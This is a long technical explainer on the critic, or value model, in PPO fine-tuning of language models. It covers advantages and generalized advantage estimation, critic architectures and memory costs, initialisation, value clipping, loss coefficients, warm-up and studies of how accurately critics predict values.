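# Value heads and critic networks in PPO fine-tuning of language models

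## What does a critic do when a language model is trained with PPO?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The system being trained acts and receives a score, and PPO makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. PPO became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written requests, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

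A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one of them. During PPO training, this model is called the policy, or actor. PPO also uses a second learned function, the critic or value model, which predicts from a partly written response how much reward the finished response will earn. The critic is usually a language model too, with a small output layer (the value head) that returns a single number instead of token probabilities.

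At each token, the critic predicts how well the response will turn out, but it doesn't generate any text. PPO uses this prediction as a baseline, making the token more likely if the response turns out better than predicted and less likely if it turns out worse.

### Text generation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule that leads from one state to the next, and rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the standard translation for text. Each response is an episode and each token is an action. The state is the prompt together with the response so far. With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response,

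$$s_t = (x, y_{<t}), \qquad a_t = y_t .$$

The next state is the current one with the new token appended, so the transitions are deterministic, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling. The episode ends at a special end-of-sequence token.

The main reward arrives only at the end of the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score responses. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then trained a model to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program instead checks the answer, such as the result of a math problem.

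RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} .$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty (0.05 in the paper's main runs). The penalty is called a KL penalty because the average of the logarithm over the policy's samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. It encourages the policy to keep exploring and keeps its responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

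The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token. Suppose the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the starting model gave it 0.25. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for that token is $0.05 \times \ln 2$, or about 0.035. In NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, a guide to the company's training library, each response token gets its own KL penalty, and the last token also gets the score. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many people training reasoning models have stopped using the penalty, and NVIDIA's example configuration sets it to zero.

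Ouyang and colleagues call their task a "bandit environment", meaning a problem with a single decision, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one reward. The task can be described equally accurately by treating the whole response as one action or each token as an action. A critic that gives a value at every token uses the second description, because under the first there are no steps between the prompt and the final score at which to make a prediction.

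### Return, value, baseline and advantage

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come,

$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. The value of a state is the return that the policy earns from it on average, and the action value $Q$ is the same average after a particular token:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t], \qquad Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t, a_t].$$

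The advantage, $A^\pi = Q^\pi - V^\pi$, is how much better this token is than what the policy does on average from the same point. In the simplest RLVR setting, with reward 1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise, no penalty and $\gamma = 1$, the value $V^\pi$ is the probability that the policy will reach a correct answer from this partial response.

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which move the policy's parameters along

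$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the sampled token more likely, and the weight $\Psi_t$ sets the size and sign of the step. Using the return as the weight gives the correct direction on average, but the estimate is noisy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the variance grows with the length of the episode, because the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others. A language model's response may be thousands of tokens long and receive only one reward.

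The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate $b(s_t)$ of the reward to expect. It must not depend on the token that the policy has just sampled. Under that condition the subtraction leaves the expected gradient as it was:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}$$

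$$= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0 .$$

The probabilities always sum to one, so they cannot all rise together, and a baseline $b$ that is the same for every action $a$ adds zero to the gradient on average. If $b$ depended on $a$, it could not be factored out of the sum and this argument would fail.

Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, each with probability 0.5, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. Without a baseline, the update to the rewarded token's logit (its score before conversion into a probability) is 0.5 when that token is sampled and 0 when the other is. With a baseline of 0.5, the update is 0.25 whichever token is sampled. The average update is 0.25 in both cases, but the baseline removes the variation between samples.

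Using $V^\pi(s_t)$ as the baseline turns the weight into an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues say this gives close to the lowest possible variance. That is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. If the good token in the small case already has probability 0.9, subtracting the expected reward of 0.9 makes the update noisier than subtracting nothing. The average update is correct either way.

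The exact values are unknown, however. A researcher can estimate the value of one partial response by sampling many continuations and averaging their rewards, and this average is called a Monte Carlo value. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) does this at 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses to check a critic. Doing the same at every token of every training response would take far more compute than the training itself, so PPO instead trains a network $V_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, to approximate the value.

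### The critic and the reward model

The critic and the reward model are easy to confuse because both return a single number for a piece of text and, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* notes, they typically have the same architecture. The reward model scores a finished response, and the policy learns to increase that score. At each token, the critic predicts the return from the unfinished response. One pass over the text produces all of these predictions, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. If the trainer uses a KL penalty, the critic predicts the reward minus the penalties still to come.

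The reward model also stays fixed while PPO runs, whereas the critic has to keep learning. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* explains that a fixed reward model provides a stable objective, but the expected return changes with the policy. For example, a policy might complete a half-written proof correctly 40% of the time at first and 70% of the time after some training. Each finished proof still gets the same score, but the correct prediction for the half-written proof has risen from 0.4 to 0.7. A critic that still predicted 0.4 would overrate almost every ending.

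The reward model is fixed only within one run. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons from the current best policy, training a new reward model on them, and repeating the process. In RLVR there may be no reward model, since a program does the scoring, but a critic's job is the same.

### Prediction errors and generalized advantage estimation

The critic's predictions become advantages by way of its errors. The prediction error at step $t$, also known as the temporal-difference residual, is

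$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

with the value after the last token set to zero. It compares what the critic predicted before the token with the reward at that token plus what the critic predicts afterwards. For most tokens the reward is zero or a small KL charge, so $\delta_t$ is little more than the change in the prediction.

In text generation, unlike in robotics, transitions are deterministic, so the action value is just $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$, as Lambert notes. With an exact critic, $\delta_t$ would therefore equal the token's advantage, with no sampling noise. If a token raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8, its advantage is 0.3.

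Real critics make mistakes, and those mistakes pass directly into $\delta_t$. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues analysed in their 2015 paper, hedges by adding up later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \text{or, working backwards,} \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

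The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the error at the current token, so it has low variance but is biased wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once, which leaves $\hat{A}_t = G_t - V_\phi(s_t)$, the observed return minus the baseline. This estimate is unbiased however bad the critic is, but it is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the response.

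Although $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ play similar roles in the formula, they affect the gradient differently. A $\gamma$ below 1 changes the quantity being estimated and biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, while a $\lambda$ below 1 adds bias only to the extent that the critic is wrong. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response would be multiplied by about 0.00004 at the first token, so practitioners set $\gamma = 1$ for text. Stiennon and colleagues combined this with $\lambda = 0.95$ in 2020, and NVIDIA's guide still gives the same values as defaults.

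The 2015 paper's evidence for a $\lambda$ near 0.95 comes from simulated walking robots, where values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually did best. Such a value is less obviously right for long texts. Only the prediction error at the last token contains the final score, and with $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, that error has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, roughly 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. The advantages of early tokens in a long response therefore depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions, so the critic's accuracy matters a great deal.

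### A three-token example

For example, a three-token response might earn a final reward of 1, with no KL penalty. If the critic predicts 0.4 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.8 before the third, the prediction errors are $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$ and $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$.

| Token | Critic's value before it | Reward | Prediction error | Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ |
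|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both at 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's value at that point. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.95 and working backwards from the last token gives advantages of 0.2 for the third token, $0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.49$ for the second, and $0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.49 \approx 0.566$ for the first. All three tokens become more likely, but the last gets the smallest push because the critic already predicted a good result by then.

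Suppose the same response fails, with a final reward of 0 and the same predictions. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantages are −0.4, −0.5 and −0.8. At $\lambda = 0$ they are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.8, so PPO would reinforce the first two tokens and penalize only the third. This assigns credit correctly if the critic's prediction of 0.8 before the last token was accurate, but otherwise it reinforces the first two tokens for no reason.

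### The policy's objective and the critic's loss

Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. Stiennon and colleagues went over each batch four times. After the first step the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio of the new probability of a token to its old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big].$$

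PPO maximises this objective, in which $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. The clip holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose the second token of the example had probability 0.10 when it was generated. Its advantage is positive, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat. If the advantage were negative, the objective would rise as the probability fell to 0.08 and then stay flat. Because PPO takes the minimum of the two terms, the clip removes the gradient only when the probability has already moved far enough in the desired direction. If it has moved the wrong way, the full gradient remains.

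Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because training went badly wrong on one task.

The critic has an objective of its own, the value loss, which PPO minimises:

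$$L^{\text{VF}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\phi(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The critic's target is either the observed return or, in *Hista and Numca* (2026), the critic's own prediction plus the estimated advantage, held constant during the update. The two are equal at $\lambda = 1$. In the successful three-token response, both are then 1 at every position, and the squared errors are 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the second target is about 0.966, 0.99 and 1 at the three positions. Some implementations, including NVIDIA's, can also limit how far a prediction moves in one update, much as the clip limits the policy.

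*TPPO* (2026) observes that when the only reward comes at the end, every state in a response has the same observed target. A single success therefore does not show which token made the difference, and the critic has to learn this from many responses. When responses with similar beginnings sometimes earn a reward of 1 and sometimes 0, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of those rewards, which is the expected reward. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual critics learn to predict it.

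The advantages have to be calculated before the critic is updated on the batch. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the critic first fits the batch perfectly. All prediction errors would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. NVIDIA's library updates the critic before the policy, but it calculates the advantages before either update.

A separate critic has its own transformer and influences the policy only through the advantages. In a shared-trunk design, the policy and value outputs read the same transformer layers, and the trainer adds their losses together, so the value loss also changes layers that the policy uses to choose tokens. Expected reward may be readable from the policy's activations for reasons other than the critic's training, and even if that training put it there, the policy may not use it.

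Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) have no critic and instead compare each response with others to the same prompt. According to *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), PPO estimates an advantage for each token, while GRPO and RLOO estimate one for the whole response. In the three-token example, if the other responses to the prompt had an average reward of 0.4, RLOO would give every token an advantage of 0.6, including the last, whose advantage was only 0.2 with the critic.

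## How are critics built, initialised and trained?

A critic consists of a transformer and a value head. At every token position the transformer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in many models with 7 billion parameters). To choose the next token, a language model multiplies the hidden state by a large matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A value head instead multiplies it by a single column of weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$:

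$$V_\phi(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b .$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last token of $s_t$, so the prediction before the first response token comes from the last token of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues built their critics this way, replacing the layer that scores tokens in a GPT-3 model with a projection to a single number.

A value head with 4,096 inputs has only 4,097 parameters, so the choices that matter are which transformer supplies those inputs and which weights the value loss updates.

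### Five designs

In practice, the designs differ mainly in how much memory they need. Ouyang and colleagues stored 16-bit weights with 32-bit master copies and trained with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight. If the averages take 32 bits each and the gradients 16, a trained weight needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 2 = 16 bytes, while a frozen weight needs 2. Training a policy with 7 billion parameters then takes about 112 GB, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. The table gives the critic's memory use, calculated the same way.

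| Design | Weights that the value loss trains | Extra memory for the critic of a 7B policy | Can the value loss change the policy's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate full-size critic | A second transformer and its value head | About 112 GB | No |
| Shared trunk with a value head | The policy's own transformer and the value head | About 66 kB | Yes |
| Shared trunk with a stop-gradient | The value head only | About 66 kB | No |
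| Shared frozen base with separate low-rank adapters | The critic's adapters and value head | About 1 GB, if the adapters are 1% of the base's size | No |
| Smaller critic (1B in this case) | A smaller transformer and its value head | About 16 GB | No |

The last column leaves out the critic's indirect influence through the advantages, which all five designs share.

A shared trunk also saves computation, because one pass over the text gives both the token scores and the values. A stop-gradient between the trunk and the value head keeps that saving while preventing the value loss from updating the trunk. The head can then use only the information that the policy's training leaves in the hidden states, so it works much like a probe trained alongside the policy.

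Low-rank adapters are small trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. For example, a frozen $4{,}096 \times 4{,}096$ matrix $W$ becomes $W + BA$, where $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows. Together, $B$ and $A$ hold about 131,000 weights, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. The policy and the critic can each have their own adapters on one frozen base, as in Hydra-RLHF. Switching the adapters off recovers the starting model, which the KL penalty needs. This design saves memory but not much computation, because the base still has to run once for the policy and once for the critic. The "No" in the table applies only if the adapters are separate. If the policy and critic shared adapters, the value loss would change the policy.

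### From a shared network to a separate one

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the first well-known use of PPO on a language model, the critic was a value head on the policy's own trunk. The paper gives its PPO settings in a few lines, and most of what is known about its critic comes from the code that OpenAI released with it. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) examines that code and reproduces its learning curves. The value head processes the prompt and response together. In the writing-style tasks, a 64-token prompt and a 24-token response gave 88 values in one pass, one for each token.

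Stiennon and colleagues moved the critic into a separate transformer, the same size as the policy, because value updates in a shared network could partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training. In a direct comparison, the separate critic reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

That comparison is good evidence for the separate design as a whole, but weaker evidence for the reason they gave. As they point out, a separate critic can also start from the trained reward model, unlike a value head on the policy. It also has a whole transformer for predicting value. Either advantage could explain some of the gap, even if value updates did little harm to the shared policy.

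For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the critic separate from the policy but no longer matched its size to the policy's. They trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, each with a 6-billion-parameter critic initialised from the same reward model. Reward models with 175 billion parameters sometimes reached a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic, and they would have greatly increased the compute PPO needed. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to equally strong policies. Using the same starting critic for every policy also made it easier to compare policies of different sizes. More recent work on reasoning models, such as AsyPPO, has again used critics smaller than the policy.

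InstructGPT's value loss did not update the policy's weights, so any information about expected reward in the policy's activations must have come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or the policy updates.

A policy and critic can start from the same model without sharing a trunk. Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned one supervised model into both the policy and the reward model, then copied the reward model to make the critic. The policy and critic therefore probably had many similar features, but their weights were separate.

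### What current libraries do

Open-source libraries have made the same move. TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning, long offered a class called `AutoModelForCausalLMWithValueHead`, which adds a value head to a language model alongside its usual token head, so the two heads share a trunk. The value head is a dropout layer, which can randomly set some of its inputs to zero during training, followed by one linear layer.

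TRL's current PPO trainer takes the policy and the critic as separate models, passed as `model` and `value_model`, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation page. If the user asks for adapters, the trainer adds them to the policy. The trainer is now in the part of TRL marked experimental.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the 2020 summarisation work and lists more than 20 implementation details. The team trained openly released Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

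NVIDIA's NeMo RL library also has a separate critic with the same architecture as the policy. To limit GPU memory use, it keeps the critic in CPU memory and moves it to the GPUs only when the critic is predicting values or being trained.

| Work or library | Critic | Where its weights start | Learning rate for the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Value head on the policy | The policy, with the head at zero | $1.41 \times 10^{-5}$ (style), $7.07 \times 10^{-6}$ (summaries), same as the policy |
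| Stiennon and colleagues | Separate, same size as the policy | The reward model | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ (1.3B), $7 \times 10^{-6}$ (6.7B) |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Separate, always 6B | The reward model | $9 \times 10^{-6}$, or $5 \times 10^{-6}$ with the 175B policy |
| Huang and colleagues | Separate | The reward model | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, same as the policy |
| NVIDIA's example | Separate, same architecture as the policy | The same model as the policy | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |

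### One training step

NVIDIA's guide lists the stages of a PPO step in NeMo RL, and the order is much the same elsewhere.

1. The policy writes responses. In the example configuration it writes 16 for each of 32 prompts, 512 in all.
2. A program or a reward model scores every finished response. NVIDIA's example rescales scores of 0 and 1 to −1 and 1.
3. The critic reads each response and predicts a value at every token, and the trainer stores these values.
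4. The policy computes the log-probability of every token in the responses, which PPO needs for its probability ratio.
5. The trainer turns the scores and the stored values into advantages with GAE, and into targets for the critic.
6. The critic takes a gradient step on the value loss.
7. The policy takes a gradient step on the clipped objective.

The trainer runs the last two stages four times on the same 512 responses, keeping the advantages fixed, and then samples new responses. NVIDIA takes its order of updates from another open-source library, veRL. With separate networks and fixed advantages, the order within a round doesn't affect the result, because neither update uses anything the other changes. With a shared trunk, the two stages become one gradient step on the sum of the losses.

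The number of updates per batch varies. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch of 512 responses and updated the weights once per pass. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass over each batch of 512, split it into eight minibatches of 64, and updated the weights after each minibatch.

A reward model is trained to score text only at the token that ends a response, so its score for an unfinished response is meaningless. Huang and colleagues recommend giving every response without an end token a fixed score of −1. This also trains the policy to finish within the length limit, and the critic then has to learn to predict −1 for responses that are likely to exceed the limit.

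In the fifth stage, many trainers also normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which Huang and colleagues call whitening. If the three-token response from the earlier example were the whole batch, its advantages at $\lambda = 1$ would change from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 to about 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. PPO would then make the last token less likely, although the response succeeded and every original advantage was positive. In a real batch, which contains many responses, subtracting the mean mostly corrects for a critic whose value estimates are generally too high or too low.

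Some trainers also whiten the rewards, but without shifting their mean. Huang and colleagues compared models with and without this step and found that whitening the rewards led to shorter summaries, which the judge preferred less often.

### Where the critic starts

A critic that shares the policy's transformer needs only a new head. OpenAI's 2019 code set the head's weights and bias to zero, so it initially predicted 0 for any text. This was a sensible first guess because OpenAI had normalised the reward model so that responses from the starting policy scored 0 on average, with a variance of 1.

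Starting at zero also gives the shared trunk a little protection. The value loss reaches the transformer through the hidden state, and its gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 = 2\,\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)\,w .$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the value loss changes only the head in the first update. From the second update on, $w$ is no longer zero, so the value loss also changes the policy's layers, weakly at first.

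The same code gave the reward model's head random weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. If the entries of the hidden state are around 1 in size, the head's outputs have a standard deviation close to 1. A value head initialised this way would make random errors as large as the real differences between rewards, and gradients from these errors would reach the trunk from the first update.

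A separate critic usually starts from the reward model when there is one. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work, say this can greatly improve the first policy gradients and reduce the policy's drift during training. The idea is plausible because the reward model has already learned to tell good summaries from bad ones. But it was never trained on unfinished text, so its outputs there are a poor substitute for values.

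In one of their examples, a 1B reward model gave a finished summary a score of 0.65, but its output at the earlier tokens was almost always negative. It was −4.87 at the first token, −4.99 at the fourth and −7.04 at the fifth, the word "for". In the summary's closing words, "leave me alone?", the output rose from −3.93 at "me" to −1.83 at "alone" and 0.24 at the question mark.

A critic copied from this reward model would start with these numbers as its predictions. Ignoring the KL penalty, its prediction error would be −7.04 + 4.99 = −2.05 for the word "for", 2.10 for "alone" and 2.07 for the question mark. At a low $\lambda$, PPO would therefore discourage "for" and strongly encourage the last tokens, even though nothing suggests that they improved the summary. At $\lambda = 1$, it would give the second token an advantage of 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52, mostly because the prediction before it was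 far too low. So the reward model's initial predictions probably help the critic less than the features in its layers, which let it learn quickly.

Huang and colleagues found that the trained critic behaved like a reward model for every token, predicting the final return throughout the response.

In RLVR there is often no reward model from which to initialise the critic. NVIDIA's configuration starts the critic from the same model as the policy, which supplies the transformer but has not been trained to predict reward. When scores are −1 and 1, an initial prediction near zero corresponds to a 50% chance that the policy solves the prompt. This is far off for prompts the policy almost always or almost never solves.

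### Value clipping

OpenAI's 2019 code already limited how far the critic's predictions could move on one batch of responses, in the same way as the company's earlier PPO code for games and robots. With $V_{\text{old}}$ for the stored prediction and $R$ for the target, NVIDIA's value loss is

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\big((V_\phi - R)^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}} - R)^2\big), \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = \text{clip}(V_\phi,\ V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon_v,\ V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon_v).$$

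Suppose the stored prediction is 0.4, the target is 1 and $\epsilon_v$ is 0.2. As the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the loss falls from 0.18 to 0.08. Above 0.6, the clipped term stays at $(0.6-1)^2$ and is the larger one, so the gradient is zero. If the prediction dropped to 0.1 instead, the unclipped term would be larger and its full gradient would push the prediction back up. Like the policy's clip, the value clip removes the gradient only for changes that improve the objective.

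The critic's clip range is in units of reward, while the policy's applies to a ratio of probabilities. Huang and colleagues set both to 0.2. NVIDIA's example also uses 0.2 for the critic, although the library leaves value clipping off by default. On NVIDIA's scale from −1 to 1, 0.2 is a tenth of the full range, but it is a much smaller fraction of the 1B reward model's scale. There, a prediction moving in steps of 0.2 would need about 28 batches to get from −4.87 to 0.65. This limit isn't strict, because updates for other tokens also move the prediction, but clipping can slow the critic when its errors are largest. Huang and colleagues trained for about 1,950 batches, so a delay of this size would matter only near the beginning.

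### The value-loss coefficient

In a shared trunk, the trainer minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = -L^{\text{CLIP}} + c_1 L^{\text{VF}} .$$

The coefficient $c_1$ sets the weight of the value loss. If it is too high, the trunk changes mainly to predict rewards. If it is too low, the critic learns slowly and the advantage estimates are poor.

The right value-loss coefficient also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model's scores and the critic's predictions both double, the value loss quadruples, but the policy loss stays the same if the trainer normalises the advantages. With a coefficient that works for one reward model, the value loss may therefore dominate the trunk's gradient updates when another reward model is used.

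With a separate critic there is nothing to trade off, since no weight receives both gradients. Under plain gradient descent, the coefficient would simply multiply the critic's learning rate. Adam complicates this, because it divides each weight's average gradient $\hat m$ by the square root of its average squared gradient $\hat v$. With learning rate $\alpha$ and a small constant $\varepsilon$, multiplying the loss by $c_1$ gives the update

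$$-\alpha\,\frac{c_1 \hat m}{c_1\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon} .$$

When the gradients are large compared with $\varepsilon$, $c_1$ almost cancels out. When they are small, the denominator is close to $\varepsilon$, so $c_1$ scales the update as a learning rate would.

Hugging Face's engineers found that the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions of Adam treat $\varepsilon$ differently in the first steps of training. With the same nominal settings, the PyTorch version changed the policy about six times as much as the TensorFlow version over the first two epochs, as measured by an approximate KL divergence. Gradients in that system were evidently small enough for $\varepsilon$ to matter. The engineers measured the policy's updates, but the value head shared the same network and optimiser.

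Huang and colleagues set $c_1$ to 0.1, and NVIDIA's example lowers the library's default of 1.0 to 0.4. Both use separate critics and a form of Adam, so the coefficient probably matters less than it would if the critic shared a trunk with the policy. It can still affect training through gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. NVIDIA's example sets this limit to 1.0 for the critic, and fewer gradients reach it when the coefficient is smaller.

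### Learning rates and critic warm-up

Setting the critic's learning rate directly is simpler, and a separate critic makes this easy. NVIDIA notes that the critic's rate is typically higher than the policy's. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023), which trained summarisers to avoid claims unsupported by the source text, also used different rates for the two. Because the best values were highly correlated, it first searched for a good critic rate with the policy fixed, then tuned the policy's rate.

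The same work found that the critic needed a few iterations at the start of training before its estimates were accurate enough not to harm the policy. This matters more for language models than in most reinforcement learning, where the policy and the critic both begin with random weights. A language model has already been trained extensively when PPO begins, so bad advantages can do more damage.

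Critic warm-up deals with this by training the critic alone for a while. In NeMo RL, a user can set the step at which policy training begins. The default is 0, which means no warm-up, and NVIDIA's guide gives 10 as an example. During those ten steps the policy still generates responses and the program still scores them, so with 512 responses per step the warm-up uses 5,120 responses without improving the policy. The critic's task is easier during warm-up because the values it has to learn don't change while the policy is fixed. VC-PPO, a variant of PPO for long reasoning, includes a similar stage of critic pretraining as part of the method.

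Critic warm-up is different from learning-rate warm-up, which many trainers also use. Ouyang and colleagues raised the learning rate from a tenth of its peak over the first ten iterations. The policy still learned during those iterations, but more slowly and using advantages computed with an untrained critic.

To judge whether the critic is ready, NVIDIA's library reports its explained variance,

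$$1 - \frac{\text{Var}(R - V)}{\text{Var}(R)},$$

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that gives every text the same value. The measure ignores constant errors, so a critic whose predictions were all exactly 5 too low would still score 1. The average prediction and average return, which the library also logs, would reveal the mistake.

Critic warm-up is harder when the critic and policy share a trunk. Training the critic first would change the layers that the policy uses to choose tokens, so the policy would drift before it was trained on any rewards. To avoid that, the trainer would have to stop the value loss's gradients at the value head during warm-up, which would limit the critic to the features already in the policy.

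## How well do critics predict, and what has been done to improve them?

A critic whose predictions hardly change during a response has learned little about which step went wrong, so training on the value loss can add very little of that information to a trunk it shares with the policy. If the critic is a separate network, its predictions give PPO a baseline that reflects little of what happens after the prompt.

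The value loss is a poor measure of a critic's accuracy because its targets are the outcomes of single responses, and even perfect predictions differ from these. If the policy succeeds half the time from some point in a response, the correct prediction there is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 whether the response succeeds or fails. Researchers therefore check critics against Monte Carlo values, which average the outcomes of many sampled continuations.

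### Flat predictions within a response

*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, from September 2026, reports a check of this kind. Its team trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on the maths problems of DAPO-Math-17k, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. From each intermediate point they tested, the policy wrote 128 to 256 continuations, enough to bring the 95% confidence interval within about 0.06 of the estimate. The Monte Carlo values often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's predictions stayed nearly level and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The team calls this value flattening.

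As training went on, the same critic's average prediction over each response distinguished successful responses from failed ones more accurately, while less and less of the variation in its predictions lay within responses. But each batch contained eight responses to each of 64 prompts, so a critic could distinguish successes from failures well just by predicting how hard each prompt was. If the policy solved half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a critic that distinguished only between the two halves would rank a random success above a random failure 90% of the time, counting ties as half.

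*TPPO* (October 2026) reports how often a critic correctly predicts whether the value rises or falls between neighbouring points in a response. The experiment used Qwen3-8B-Base and estimated the Monte Carlo value at each of nine points from 128 continuations. A standard PPO critic predicted the direction correctly 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint tested and 45.9% at the last. When the policy wrongly claimed in one response that $x = 0$ was the only solution, the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

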